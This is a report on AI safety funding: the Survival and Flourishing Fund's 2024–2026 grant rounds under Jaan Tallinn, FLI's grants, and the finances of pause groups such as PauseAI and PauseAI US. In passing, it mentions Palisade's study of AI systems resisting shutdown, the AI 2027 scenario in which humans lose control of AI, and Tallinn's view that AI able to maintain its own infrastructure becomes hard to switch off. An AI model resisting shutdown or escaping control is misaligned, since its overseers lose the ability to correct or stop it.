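- $300,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls about AI and presses for regulation

The committee also gave $200,000 with no conditions to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and was a Recommender in the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

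These grants reflect Tallinn's own views more directly than the grants on SFF's other lists do, because he takes part in the discussions and nobody has to apply. They are also the hardest to assess from outside, since SFF publishes neither the votes nor the voters' names.

### Twelve Recommenders and $34 million in 2025

The 2025 round had three tracks: Main, Freedom and Fairness. The Main Track had no special theme. SFF had introduced the other two a year earlier because it thought that a consensus of reviewers could neglect values associated with one side of politics. Its guidance for applicants defines a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power, and a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine anyone's chances in life. Recommenders in any track could fund any eligible applicant.

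SFF expected to distribute between $10 million and $20 million. The Recommenders proposed $34.33 million, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows:

| Track | Recommenders | Recommended | SFF's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two anonymous | $14.97 million | $6–12 million |
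| Freedom | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one anonymous | $13.99 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness | Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman | $1.80 million | $2–4 million |
| Synthetic Mean | Simulated | $3.58 million | None given |

On average, each Freedom Recommender directed $4.7 million, each Main Recommender $2.5 million and each Fairness Recommender $0.6 million. Tallinn's curves largely determine how much each person directs, so these differences are better evidence of his judgement than any single grant. The Freedom Track directed only $3.29 million in 2024, when Watson and Mowshowitz were also on it, and Tallinn seems to have liked its recommendations.

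Applicants that had flagged their projects for the Freedom Track received $11.82 million from all the Recommenders combined, and most of them had also flagged the Fairness Track. At least $2.2 million of the Freedom Recommenders' money therefore went to applicants that had not flagged the Freedom Track, so the Freedom total should not be read as funding for projects about freedom.

Several Recommenders lead organisations that received grants. Bourgon is chief executive of MIRI and Soares is its president. MIRI received $1.607 million, of which only $46,000 came from their track and $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track. Watson founded EthicsNet, whose Creed.Space project received $80,000. Nearly all of that came from the Freedom Track, where two other people could have recommended the project.

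SFF lets Recommenders publicly disown a grant they dislike. In 2025 they did so for two recipients, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, but not for any advocacy group.

About $9.7 million of the total, or 28%, was in matching pledges. Some of this money may never reach the recipients, since several of the pledges had deadlines that ran until September 2026.

### Who received the advocacy money

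*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside count of the round, puts AI at 86% of the money and biosecurity at 7%. Most of the AI money funded research, training or policy analysis. The table below lists nine recipients that spend a large part of their work trying to change public opinion, law or company conduct. The Synthetic Mean accounts for most of the money not shown in the two track columns.

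| Recipient | Total | From the Main Track | From the Freedom Track | New matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | $958,000 | $584,000 | — |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $477,000 | $441,000 | $928,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $445,000 | $228,000 | — |
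| Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) | $600,000 | $114,000 | $391,000 | — |
| Encode | $516,000 | $12,000 | $504,000 | — |
| Center for Humane Technology | $468,000 | $344,000 | $92,000 | — |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $33,000 | $331,000 | — |

The top three were also the three largest recipients in the whole round.

Five of the nine mainly lobby or campaign: the AI Policy Institute, the Action Fund, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and the Secure AI Project. Together they received $3.8 million, or 11% of the round. The Center for Humane Technology fits this group least clearly because it also campaigns about social media. Only Encode and the Center mainly address the general public, and they received just under 3% of the round.

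The other four combine advocacy with research. MIRI began as a research institute but now gives priority to persuading the public and governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which humans lose control of AI development. Palisade studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, such as resistance to being shut down, partly to alert the public and officials. CivAI builds demonstrations that show people what AI can do. These four bring the total to $9.1 million, or 27%.

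A still wider definition would also include the $6.1 million that went to eleven policy institutes, among them the RAND Corporation's technology policy centre, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Centre for the Governance of AI. This would raise the share to 44%, but much of the institutes' work is analysis that does not promote a particular law, so 27% is the better upper estimate.

Matching pledges affect these shares too. None of the five lobbying and campaign groups had one, so they received a larger share of the unconditional money (15%) than of the whole round (11%). By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund marks all of MIRI's $1.607 million as conditional in its running list of grants, including a $215,000 speculation grant. MIRI chose a one-to-one matching rate and a deadline of 31 December 2025, so it had to raise the same amount from others within a few months.

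Recommenders in different tracks valued advocacy very differently. The nine groups received 32% of the Freedom Track's money and 26% of the Main Track's, but barely 1% of the Fairness Track's. They received 19% of the money allocated by the Synthetic Mean, a simulated Recommender, but none of that went to MIRI or Encode. Both received large grants almost entirely because of the three people on the Freedom Track. A panel that had to agree on every grant would probably have funded less advocacy.

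A bigger budget alone would not have changed the balance much. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how it would have divided another $15 million. The Action Fund would have received up to $840,000 more, the Center for Humane Technology $440,000, the Secure AI Project $220,000 and Encode $170,000. Together, these four groups would have received 11% of the extra money, the same share that they and the AI Policy Institute received in the actual round. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, FLI's largest outside grantee on its recent lists, got nothing in the 2025 round but would have received $510,000 of the extra money.

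No pause group is on the 2025 grant list. Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation that receives money for PauseAI Global, does not appear in the simulated results either, although SFF left out very small amounts. PauseAI US was also missing from the 2024 list, and after that round it asked for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund under the heading "SFF main round did us dirty!"

### The 2026 rounds

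For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in four rounds. The Main Round, with the same three tracks, was to distribute $14 million to $28 million. Three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, were each to receive $2 million to $4 million from Tallinn and have their own Recommenders.

The Main Round alone came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its range, mainly because there was a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The individual recommendations add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's contribution was almost the same as in 2025.

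SFF expected to announce the theme round results by the end of November, but its running list does not yet include any grants from those rounds. These grants are unlikely to add much to AI risk advocacy. The self-enhancement round comes closest, because SFF presents self-enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI, but the round is for technical and philosophical research.

PauseAI Global, the surprise of the Main Round, is due $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz, making it the tenth-largest recipient. Only three organisations were awarded more of Tallinn's money without conditions. PauseAI Deutschland, the German branch, received $38,000.

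At the same time, all six of the 2025 recipients that lobby or campaign most clearly, counting MIRI, are missing from the 2026 list. They had received $5.4 million the year before. MIRI appears only as the charity that receives money for two other projects. The remaining three, the AI Futures Project, Palisade and CivAI, received $3.4 million between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) makes it possible to compare three years:

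| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 Main Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and campaign groups | $2.1 million (11%) | $3.8 million (11%) | $1.8 million (3%) |
| The same, plus groups that combine advocacy and research | $3.3 million (17%) | $9.1 million (27%) | $5.2 million (8%) |

The first row for 2024 is mostly $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, with smaller sums for the Center for AI Policy ($288,000), the AI Policy Institute, Encode and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. For 2026 it consists of the two PauseAI groups and the Institute for Family Studies, another FLI grantee, which received $295,000. The table leaves out the Center for AI Safety itself, which does both research and advocacy. Including it would raise the wider figure for 2024 by six percentage points and those for 2025 and 2026 by less than one.

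Moskovitz's money explains only part of the fall. On the wider definition, advocacy received about 10% of Tallinn's share and 6% of Moskovitz's. The missing groups may not have applied, or may have found other donors. Recommenders also change from round to round, and MIRI's jump from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.6 million in 2025 shows how much that can matter. Protest rose in SFF's lists in the same year that lobbying nearly disappeared from them. One strong year for PauseAI Global is not yet evidence of a lasting change in Tallinn's giving.

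Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, thinks SFF has used it too cautiously. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* he calls the fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. In 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, which uses the same method but plans four rounds a year with less paperwork. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its first funders, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Lightcone Commons expected to publish its first recommendations on 23 October. Advocacy groups that SFF turns down in its yearly rounds may now have somewhere else to apply, though some of the money still comes from Tallinn.

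### Tallinn's giving as a whole

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds have grown greatly since 2019, and its estimates of their size have been unreliable. The figures below are totals of the rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the later announcements.

| Year | Estimated in advance | Total of the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
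| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026 (Main Round only) | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

The total fell clearly within SFF's estimated range only in 2021. An applicant would do better to treat the top of that range as a minimum. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million that Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, distributed alongside SFF's second round.

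Tallinn also gives money outside these rounds. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge whose size depended on the price of ether. For 2024 he owed $42 million, or 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100). He gave $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software, completing the pledge.

SFF's lists account for about $39 million of the $51 million Tallinn gave in 2024. The main S-Process round supplied $19.9 million, the Initiative Committee $16.6 million and a small round on AI chips $2.7 million. Tallinn gave the other $12 million or so by other routes, to recipients who do not appear in SFF's 2024 lists. Some 2024 grants were not paid until 2025, so this breakdown is approximate.

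For 2025, SFF has announced only the total for the S-Process round, so any estimate of Tallinn's giving has to start there. He had promised the round at least $10 million and committed $34.9 million, of which $25.2 million did not depend on matching. He also reported more than $4 million in grants during the first quarter, some of which may have been speculation grants that belong to the same round. If every recipient claimed its pledge and the Initiative Committee spent as much as in 2024, the total would again be about $51 million. His giving in 2025 was therefore plausibly between $25 million and a little over $50 million, and it did not obviously fall after the pledge ended.

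One of Tallinn's newer commitments is to help fund a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which leading AI developers inspect one another's security before releasing models. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF's software, is offering the prize. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and will add up to $5 million more if other funders put in twice what he adds. His minimum contribution is about five times what he is giving PauseAI Global.

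### Where FLI and Tallinn fund together

FLI has itself used the S-Process. In the second round of 2023 it recommended about $1.5 million for four organisations, all of which Tallinn supported as well:

| Recipient | From FLI | From Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $769,000 | $60,000 |
| The Future Society | $365,000 | $11,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | $1,000 |
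| AI Impacts | $162,000 | $179,000 |

The first three work on policy, and AI Impacts studies how AI might develop and what experts expect from it. None is a campaign group. In the same round, Tallinn gave $223,000 to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT.

FLI and Tallinn funded grants together again in the 2024 round on AI chips, which paid for work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These are features built into chips that could show whether a developer is keeping to agreed limits. Tallinn gave $2.7 million, the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million, and FLI $1.0 million, most of it to universities. If these features work, they would make it easier to enforce the kind of international limits that FLI campaigns for.

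SFF and FLI also separately support many of the same organisations. Besides HITRECORD, Mila and the Institute for Family Studies, these include Encode, whose 2025 grant from SFF was twice the size of its grant from FLI, and Tarbell, for which SFF has recommended $2.1 million over three years. The Institute for Security and Technology, another FLI grantee, received $400,000 from the Initiative Committee.

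An organisation with grants from both FLI and SFF has not necessarily convinced two independent funders, because Tallinn helps to govern FLI and people who follow the same debates advise both. But their methods are very different. FLI's staff can decide on a campaign and look for groups to carry it out, whereas a group that applies to SFF has to persuade a Speculator and then at least one Recommender whom Tallinn trusts.

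## What pause and protest groups report about their funding

PauseAI, a protest group, is due about $1.5 million from SFF's 2026 round. It says it ran on less than $600,000 in total over the previous three years. Its American sister organisation, PauseAI US, nearly ran out of money at the end of 2024 after SFF's evaluators turned it down. Both groups have also received money from FLI, but FLI's lists show this for only one of them.

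### Testing SFF's 2025 list

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not include PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, Stop AI or The Midas Project in its list of recommendations for 2025. SFF may still have funded them, because it says the list covers "most" of its recommendations and that it may add others later.

The 88 entries add up to $34.33 million, the total SFF announced for the round, so the list is probably complete. It could be missing a recommendation only if SFF also left that recommendation out of the total.

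Speculation grants leave a bigger gap in SFF's figures. When these grants exceeded what the evaluators later recommended, SFF counts the excess separately, but all of that excess went to seven recipients on the list. An applicant that received a speculation grant but no later recommendation therefore appears in neither the list nor the totals, as happened to PauseAI US in 2024.

SFF's 2024 list includes The Midas Project but none of the other four, and none of the advocacy grants identified from its Initiative Committee that year went to any of the five. Tallinn also gave about $12 million in 2024 outside SFF's lists, and any of the five could have received some of that. But a large unlisted gift to PauseAI is very unlikely, because everything it received by mid-2026 had to fit within a budget of under $600,000.

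| Group | Money from FLI | Money from SFF or Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Grant announced in September 2025, amount unknown | $1,017,000 recommended from Tallinn in 2026 |
| PauseAI US | $200,000, probably in 2025 | Speculation grants by 2024, amounts unknown |
| ControlAI | None listed | None in the 2024, 2025 or 2026 lists |
| Stop AI | None listed | None in the 2024, 2025 or 2026 lists |
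| The Midas Project | None listed | A small grant in 2024 |

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, who runs a Dutch software company, founded PauseAI in May 2023. The group wants governments to sign a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its volunteers hand out leaflets, write to politicians and organise protests. In February 2026 about 300 people marched to Google DeepMind's offices in London. PauseAI UK, which helped to organise the march, calls it the largest AI protest in the world.

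Greg Colbourn paid for much of the early work. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, Meindertsma thanked him for a gift of $85,500 towards stipends for volunteers. That is exactly $90,000 less the 5% fee Manifund charges groups whose money it manages.

In September 2025 PauseAI (2025) announced a grant from FLI, which it said would make the group "bigger, better, and louder". It did not publish the amount. At the same time, it advertised four paid posts, for a policy director, a community manager and the heads of its British and French chapters.

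PauseAI does not appear on FLI's grant lists, but the announcement confirms that FLI funded it. The grant probably came from FLI's call for work on an international moratorium on training ever larger models, since that aim matches PauseAI's and FLI had planned to choose the winners in June 2025. If so, the grant was between $100,000 and $500,000, and possibly the largest gift PauseAI had received.

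Outsiders had no accounts to check any of this against. The Dutch foundation behind the group was set up in February 2024, and its first financial year ran until the end of 2025. According to PauseAI Global's *Legal Information*, its first annual report was due within the next six months. The foundation is funded by donations, grants and merchandise, and does not pay its board. It also commits to holding no more capital than its planned activities reasonably require, so it cannot build up an endowment like FLI's.

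By the summer of 2026, PauseAI expected to run out of money in October. It estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand in every area. Maxime Fournes, who became chief executive after running the French chapter, reported a "significant donation" that would extend the group's funding by two months, which would cost $50,000 at the lowest of the three budgets. If the money did run out, Fournes planned for PauseAI to go back to being run by volunteers.

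The 2026 recommendation, including Dustin Moskovitz's share, is about two and a half times what PauseAI had spent in its whole history. It would fund PauseAI for five years at the survival budget, or for a year and a half at the planned rate of growth.

National chapters do not automatically share in such a grant. PauseAI's central organisation had funded PauseAI UK only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had secured nothing beyond that. In a later appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK reported having about three months' money left at its lowest level of spending. The German chapter, by contrast, has its own SFF recommendation.

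### PauseAI US and its complaint about SFF

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, left her job to campaign full time on donations of between $400 and $10,000. PauseAI US later explained that, because it did not yet have charitable status, its first donors were people who did not need a tax deduction. Elmore also received a grant, as an individual, from Lightspeed Grants, which gave out money alongside SFF's second round in 2023. Tallinn was Lightspeed's main funder, so his money probably reached Elmore before PauseAI US legally existed.

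The group campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, but expects most of its influence to come from widening the range of policies that politicians take seriously. It planned one protest a quarter, monthly leafleting and regular workshops on writing to legislators. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, moved to Washington in August 2024 and had spoken to 16 congressional offices by late November. He wanted to reach more than 50 others within six months. He said that many of the staff he met had never heard the argument that people could lose control of AI, and that a few were open to a pause.

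In November 2024 PauseAI US (2024) told supporters that it had money only until the end of the year. It had received several speculation grants from SFF and expected more from the main round, but received nothing from it. Elmore wrote that the result had caught her "off-guard", and the group used blunter language on Manifund.

She did not give the size of the speculation grants or the sum she had applied for. The public appeal was for $150,000 to keep going until the middle of 2025, and the budget behind it was modest:

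| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $260,000 |
| Office, software, insurance and payroll tax | about $24,000 |
| Events | $7,500 to $15,000 |

The protests themselves were cheap. Almost nine tenths of the money was for three people's pay.

One donor gave $90,000, the price of a single bitcoin at the time, and said that a similar gift to PauseAI would follow. The donor was very probably Colbourn, because Meindertsma received a matching sum. The largest of the other donations visible on PauseAI US's Manifund account is $5,000. The group withdrew $94,150 and then $5,850, or $100,000 in all, so donations through Manifund covered two thirds of the target, and one donor gave nine tenths of that. PauseAI US closed the appeal because it had obtained its own charitable status and wanted to avoid Manifund's fees, not because it had reached the target. Some people who had read the discussion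 on the Effective Altruism Forum gave separately. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many donors to AI safety come from it.

SFF's reasons for rejecting the application are unknown. Applicants with speculation grants are entitled to feedback, but none had arrived when Elmore wrote. The speculation grants also guaranteed that the application would be read, but no evaluator valued it highly enough to fund it from the share of Tallinn's money they directed. In the same round, SFF recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, nearly eleven times what PauseAI US was trying to raise for half a year.

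PauseAI US recovered. Around the end of 2025, Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that its yearly budget was $440,000 and that she aimed to raise $1 million in 2026, enough to hire beyond its staff of three. She named FLI and SFF among its funders and argued that its finances were healthier than those of charities that depend on one or two EA grantmakers. However, the $200,000 from FLI would cover 45% of that budget. PauseAI US had ended its dependence on SFF partly by getting money from FLI, and Tallinn sits on FLI's board.

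### ControlAI, Stop AI and The Midas Project

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It started in Britain and expanded to the United States in 2025. It works mainly by briefing legislators and asking them to sign a public statement, but it also makes videos with YouTubers and signs up newsletter subscribers. Like PauseAI, it signed FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

Fournes says ControlAI's operating budget is "an order of magnitude above ours". PauseAI had spent about $200,000 a year on average and needed $300,000 to survive, which would put ControlAI's budget at roughly $2 million to $3 million. This is a competitor's loose comparison and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it is about right, ControlAI raised that money without any grant that appears on the FLI or SFF lists. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to publish its donors' names.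 That status does not explain its absence from SFF's lists, because SFF's evaluators have twice recommended money for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is also a 501(c)(4).

Stop AI also opposes building superintelligence, but unlike PauseAI, it is willing to break the law. Elmore says she expelled its founders from PauseAI for that reason. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over a threat attributed to a person said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence afterwards.

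Stop AI's budget and donors are the hardest to establish. If its income is below $50,000, it does not have to file a detailed tax return. SFF's published guidance does not bar funding groups that break the law, but a charity would still have to receive any money SFF recommended for Stop AI, and few fiscal sponsors would want responsibility for a campaign whose members deliberately get arrested.

The Midas Project, which is not a pause group, checks what AI companies do against what they have promised and puts public pressure on those that fall short. Tyler Johnston's Manifund entry describes this work as "AI-focused corporate campaigns and industry watchdog". The group's one clear link to Tallinn is the 2024 SFF recommendation. That round recommended roughly $200,000 in total for the AI Policy Institute, Encode and The Midas Project, so The Midas Project's share was small. It did not appear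 in the next two rounds.

### Why policy groups received more

In 2024 and 2025, protest groups received much less from SFF and FLI than some other groups did. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which does polling as well as advocacy, and $516,000 for Encode. It recommended no grants to protest groups in either year. FLI did fund protest groups, but its $1.95 million grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was almost ten times its grant to PauseAI US.

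Legal risk is the only explanation reflected in a funder's written rules. FLI requires peaceful and lawful conduct. This rules out Stop AI but not PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law in its name. Lobbying limits are a weaker explanation. PauseAI US has chosen the expenditure test, which would let a charity spending $440,000 a year use $88,000 of it for lobbying. It has also applied to create a 501(c)(4) for any lobbying beyond its limit. But the group says many charitable funders exclude political organisations altogether.

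Claims that funders worry about their reputations come mostly from other people. Anton Leicht, a writer quoted by Transformer, argues that a popular movement would tie serious AI safety organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Fournes believes that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. Neither describes a funder's decision. FLI's behaviour counts against the idea that reputation concerns funders, since it named large protests among the projects it would consider and listed its grant to PauseAI US on its own website.

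Elmore says that Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz has largely financed, gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not supporting work on a pause, and that its real motive was to protect Anthropic. She does not repeat the reasons or offer evidence for the motive. Moskovitz's $480,000 grant to PauseAI in 2026 makes it hard to believe that he objects to pause advocacy in principle, though it came three years later and went to a different organisation.

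A third possibility is that the groups were too small and disorganised to use much money. No funder has said so, and SFF does make very small grants, including one recommendation for $15,950 in 2025. But the timing is consistent with this explanation. PauseAI spent its first two years as a loose network in which about twenty people shared the leadership, and it did not have a professional executive team until December 2025. The seven-figure recommendation came in the following round. PauseAI US had also only just hired someone to run its operations when SFF rejected the group.

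The groups think this reverses cause and effect, because they cannot become organised without money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" and argues that the lack of money makes them too cautious to act when an opportunity comes. Gates used to run a grassroots group, and the organisations seeking money wrote most of the article's summaries, so the article presents the views of interested parties. It appeared on 25 November 2026, when SFF's list for the year already included a recommended grant to PauseAI, which suggests that the grant did not solve the shortage for other groups.

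There is also doubt about whether protest achieves anything. FLI came closest to stating this doubt when it asked applicants who proposed protests to show why the protests would succeed. PauseAI US has admitted that its demonstrations are often very small, and Elmore complains that people in the EA movement stayed away from them and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss her strategy. A funder could reasonably answer that the turnout was low whatever the cause. A lobbying group can point to a bill it helped draft, but PauseAI US expects to have most of its effect indirectly, by making other groups' demands look moderate. Even a well-informed evaluator would struggle to estimate the value of that effect, and research on protest does little to settle the question for groups this small.

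The 2026 round is evidence against treating any of these explanations as a fixed policy. PauseAI was still holding protests and demanding a treaty at the time, and it still had critics. Under SFF's method, a group can get funding with the support of just one enthusiastic evaluator, if Tallinn trusts that evaluator enough. The refusal of PauseAI US in 2024 may therefore reflect who was on the panel that year more than the views of large donors in general.

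### Living on small donations

Small donations have not raised much for pause groups. PauseAI UK raised about £13,000 from individuals in two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 in a year, perhaps enough for two modest salaries, but an emergency appeal probably can't keep up that pace. PauseAI US raised much more, mainly because one person donated a bitcoin. A group that relies on such gifts depends on a few wealthy donors almost as much as FLI's grantees depend on FLI, and it would have less warning if the money stopped.

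Staff make up part of the shortfall. Elmore worked without pay before PauseAI US formally existed, gave up salary when the organisation could not afford it, and donated some of what it owed her. The $150,000 appeal omits these contributions, so it understates what the work costs. Elmore said the smallest possible version of PauseAI US would be herself, paid enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

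Uncertain funding also affects what a group can plan. PauseAI US preferred a lump sum to a promise of regular gifts, because the group was too small to wait for money that might not come. But a supporter warned that it might hire people after one good year and have to lay them off the next. PauseAI now faces that risk on a larger scale, since its $1.5 million comes with no commitment for 2027.

In return, the groups get some freedom. PauseAI US offered to act as plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies, which it thought hardly any other organisation would do. Elmore attacks Anthropic and Open Philanthropy in terms that a grantee of either could not easily use. PauseAI UK says it has strong short-term incentives to dilute its message, and sees having the demand for a pause in its name as protection against them.

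Large grants do not seem to have softened the groups' demands so far. In the newsletter announcing FLI's funding, PauseAI slightly toughened its call for a pause by removing the word "temporary", which some supporters thought implied a short pause. But FLI was itself about to call for an open-ended ban on superintelligence, so the two had little to disagree about. A grant from a funder that opposes a treaty would be a better test, but none of the groups has reported one.

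Supporters can care where money comes from even when it has no conditions attached. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, objects to anonymous donations partly because they make support for a pause look like something to hide, and he wants people to see it as common sense. He relies on a board of long-standing members to keep the chapter independent. Miller is the only board member PauseAI has ever paid.

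## The funders' stated reasons and the bets behind the grants

PauseAI's budget is about to multiply because a few people with money, or with a say over it, think a halt to AI development is worth campaigning for. FLI and Tallinn have explained such choices in interviews, grant announcements and forum comments. Their explanations and grants reflect four bets. The table separates what the funders have stated from what their spending suggests.

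| Bet | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn and SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules or a halt buy more safety now than further technical research | States the case for a halt; ranking it above research is an inference from its spending | Tallinn states the need for government action, but most SFF money goes elsewhere |
| Unions, churches, parents and conservatives can win what experts alone cannot | States it | An inference from a few grants |
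| Many groups chosen by disagreeing evaluators do better than one central plan | Chooses most recipients itself | SFF states it |
| Matching pledges make recipients more independent | — | SFF and Tallinn state it |

### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn publishes a list of priorities, which SFF gives applicants as guidance. The notes to an earlier podcast interview, Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, describe it as his top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Its proposals for restricting AI include certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto and a global off-switch, and nearly all of them need a government.

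Several also depend on controlling computing power. Software and data are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so a regulator can count them. Tallinn was already thinking along these lines in 2019, well before the pause letter, when Palladium published an interview with him titled *"We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power."*

The list guides evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) but doesn't bind them. SFF says the people who approve speculation grants weigh it against SFF's mission and their own judgement. In a forum exchange, a critic told Tallinn that the list's proposals put little pressure on AI companies. The critic argued that labels were easy to introduce but weak, and that companies would overrule or ignore a veto committee as they had other supposedly independent boards. The critic suggested funding local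 coalitions against new data centres instead. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and he forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one.

Tallinn has no timetable for spending his fortune. Asked whether he had an end-game plan, he said that he was very unsure when advanced AI would arrive, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on" (Tallinn, 2025). Much of his wealth is in start-up shares that he cannot easily sell, which would limit his spending if AI advanced quickly. FLI, by contrast, holds its reserve mostly in assets it can sell and is drawing it down quickly.

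### The case for a halt

In his 2026 interview with Hsu, Tallinn explained why he wants government action. He fears that competition will push people out of AI development. For now, he argues, developers rely mainly on AI lacking certain abilities to keep it in check, which cannot last because the companies are working to supply those abilities. Once AI can maintain its own infrastructure, switching it off becomes much harder. He concludes that governments have to stop the companies because they will not stop by themselves.

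Tallinn told Hsu that FLI had debated the wording of its 2023 pause letter internally. He said FLI chose a period of six months partly to make it "very legible" that no pause was feasible without government intervention. He also said that FLI wanted to give society time to react to GPT-4. On this account, the letter's failure was useful evidence that a pause needs government intervention, but Tallinn was speaking three years later, when the failure was already known.

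Tallinn said the first serious counterexample to his claim about the companies was Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos, then its most capable model. He said he had no direct part in the decision, and he hoped that one company's restraint would ease the pressure on the others. But Anthropic could still use Mythos to develop its next model, so the delay would slow the race less than a halt in training would.

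Government action is the hardest part. Tallinn pictures a game with four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. He considers the US government the most powerful player but conflicted, because so much of the country's economic advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain. He finds what Chinese officials say "very reasonable and adult", but cannot tell what lies behind it. He thinks the rest of the world could be formidable but is "asleep at the wheel".

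Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, makes FLI's case at length in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that people should build powerful tools under human control instead of AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He wants governments to track and cap the computing power used for AI, and to hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm.

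Neither man shows that a donor should prefer campaigning to research. Tallinn comes closest, with a rough comparison of budgets. He put spending on AI infrastructure at about $1 trillion a year and agreed with Hsu that safety research gets at most $1 billion. The first figure includes energy and data centres that serve ordinary customers, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

The ratio also supports opposite conclusions. If all of Tallinn's 2024 giving had gone to research, it would have added little more than 5% to a billion-dollar field and hardly changed the balance. Slowing the trillion-dollar side would change it far more. But a field that receives a thousandth of the money may still have excellent projects that need funding.

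### Testing the case for advocacy over research

Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI policy and advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2025 and donates to PauseAI US, thinks an extra dollar should go further in policy and advocacy than in technical research, because they receive much less money. He considers AI with the wrong goals the largest existential risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. He wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. He thinks milder regulation might help, but that nobody knows how to write rules that would prevent extinction.

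A simple model shows what the argument about neglect can establish. Suppose the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its budget, so that each further dollar does less than the one before. An extra dollar is then worth k/B, where B is the field's budget and k measures how much good a given percentage increase does. Advocacy is the better buy if

k(advocacy) / k(research) > B(advocacy) / B(research).

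If advocacy had a fifth of research's budget, a 10% increase in advocacy spending would need to do only a fifth as much good as a 10% increase in research spending to match it per dollar.

Dickens's evidence concerns the right-hand side. People disagree about the left-hand side, which is how well campaigning works compared with research. Dickens himself expects the push for a ban to fail, calls it a bad plan that is less bad than the others, and says he has no strong argument for that ranking. Campaigners, unlike most researchers, also have paid opponents, whose spending can cancel out their own.

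The case for funding research is partly that it requires less cooperation than a halt. A better method for controlling AI helps if even one leading company adopts it, whereas a halt needs at least the US and Chinese governments to agree. A halt also only provides time, which helps little unless researchers use it well. Research may also produce a few very large successes, but these are hard to spot in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who was one of SFF's evaluators, complains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024) that funders find it hard to back abstract mathematics on the chance that it changes the world. He still supported such work because he was unsure how soon dangerous AI would arrive, though he gave it less weight than in 2021. He also expected governments to settle the course of AI regulation soon, which is a reason to fund advocacy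 now.

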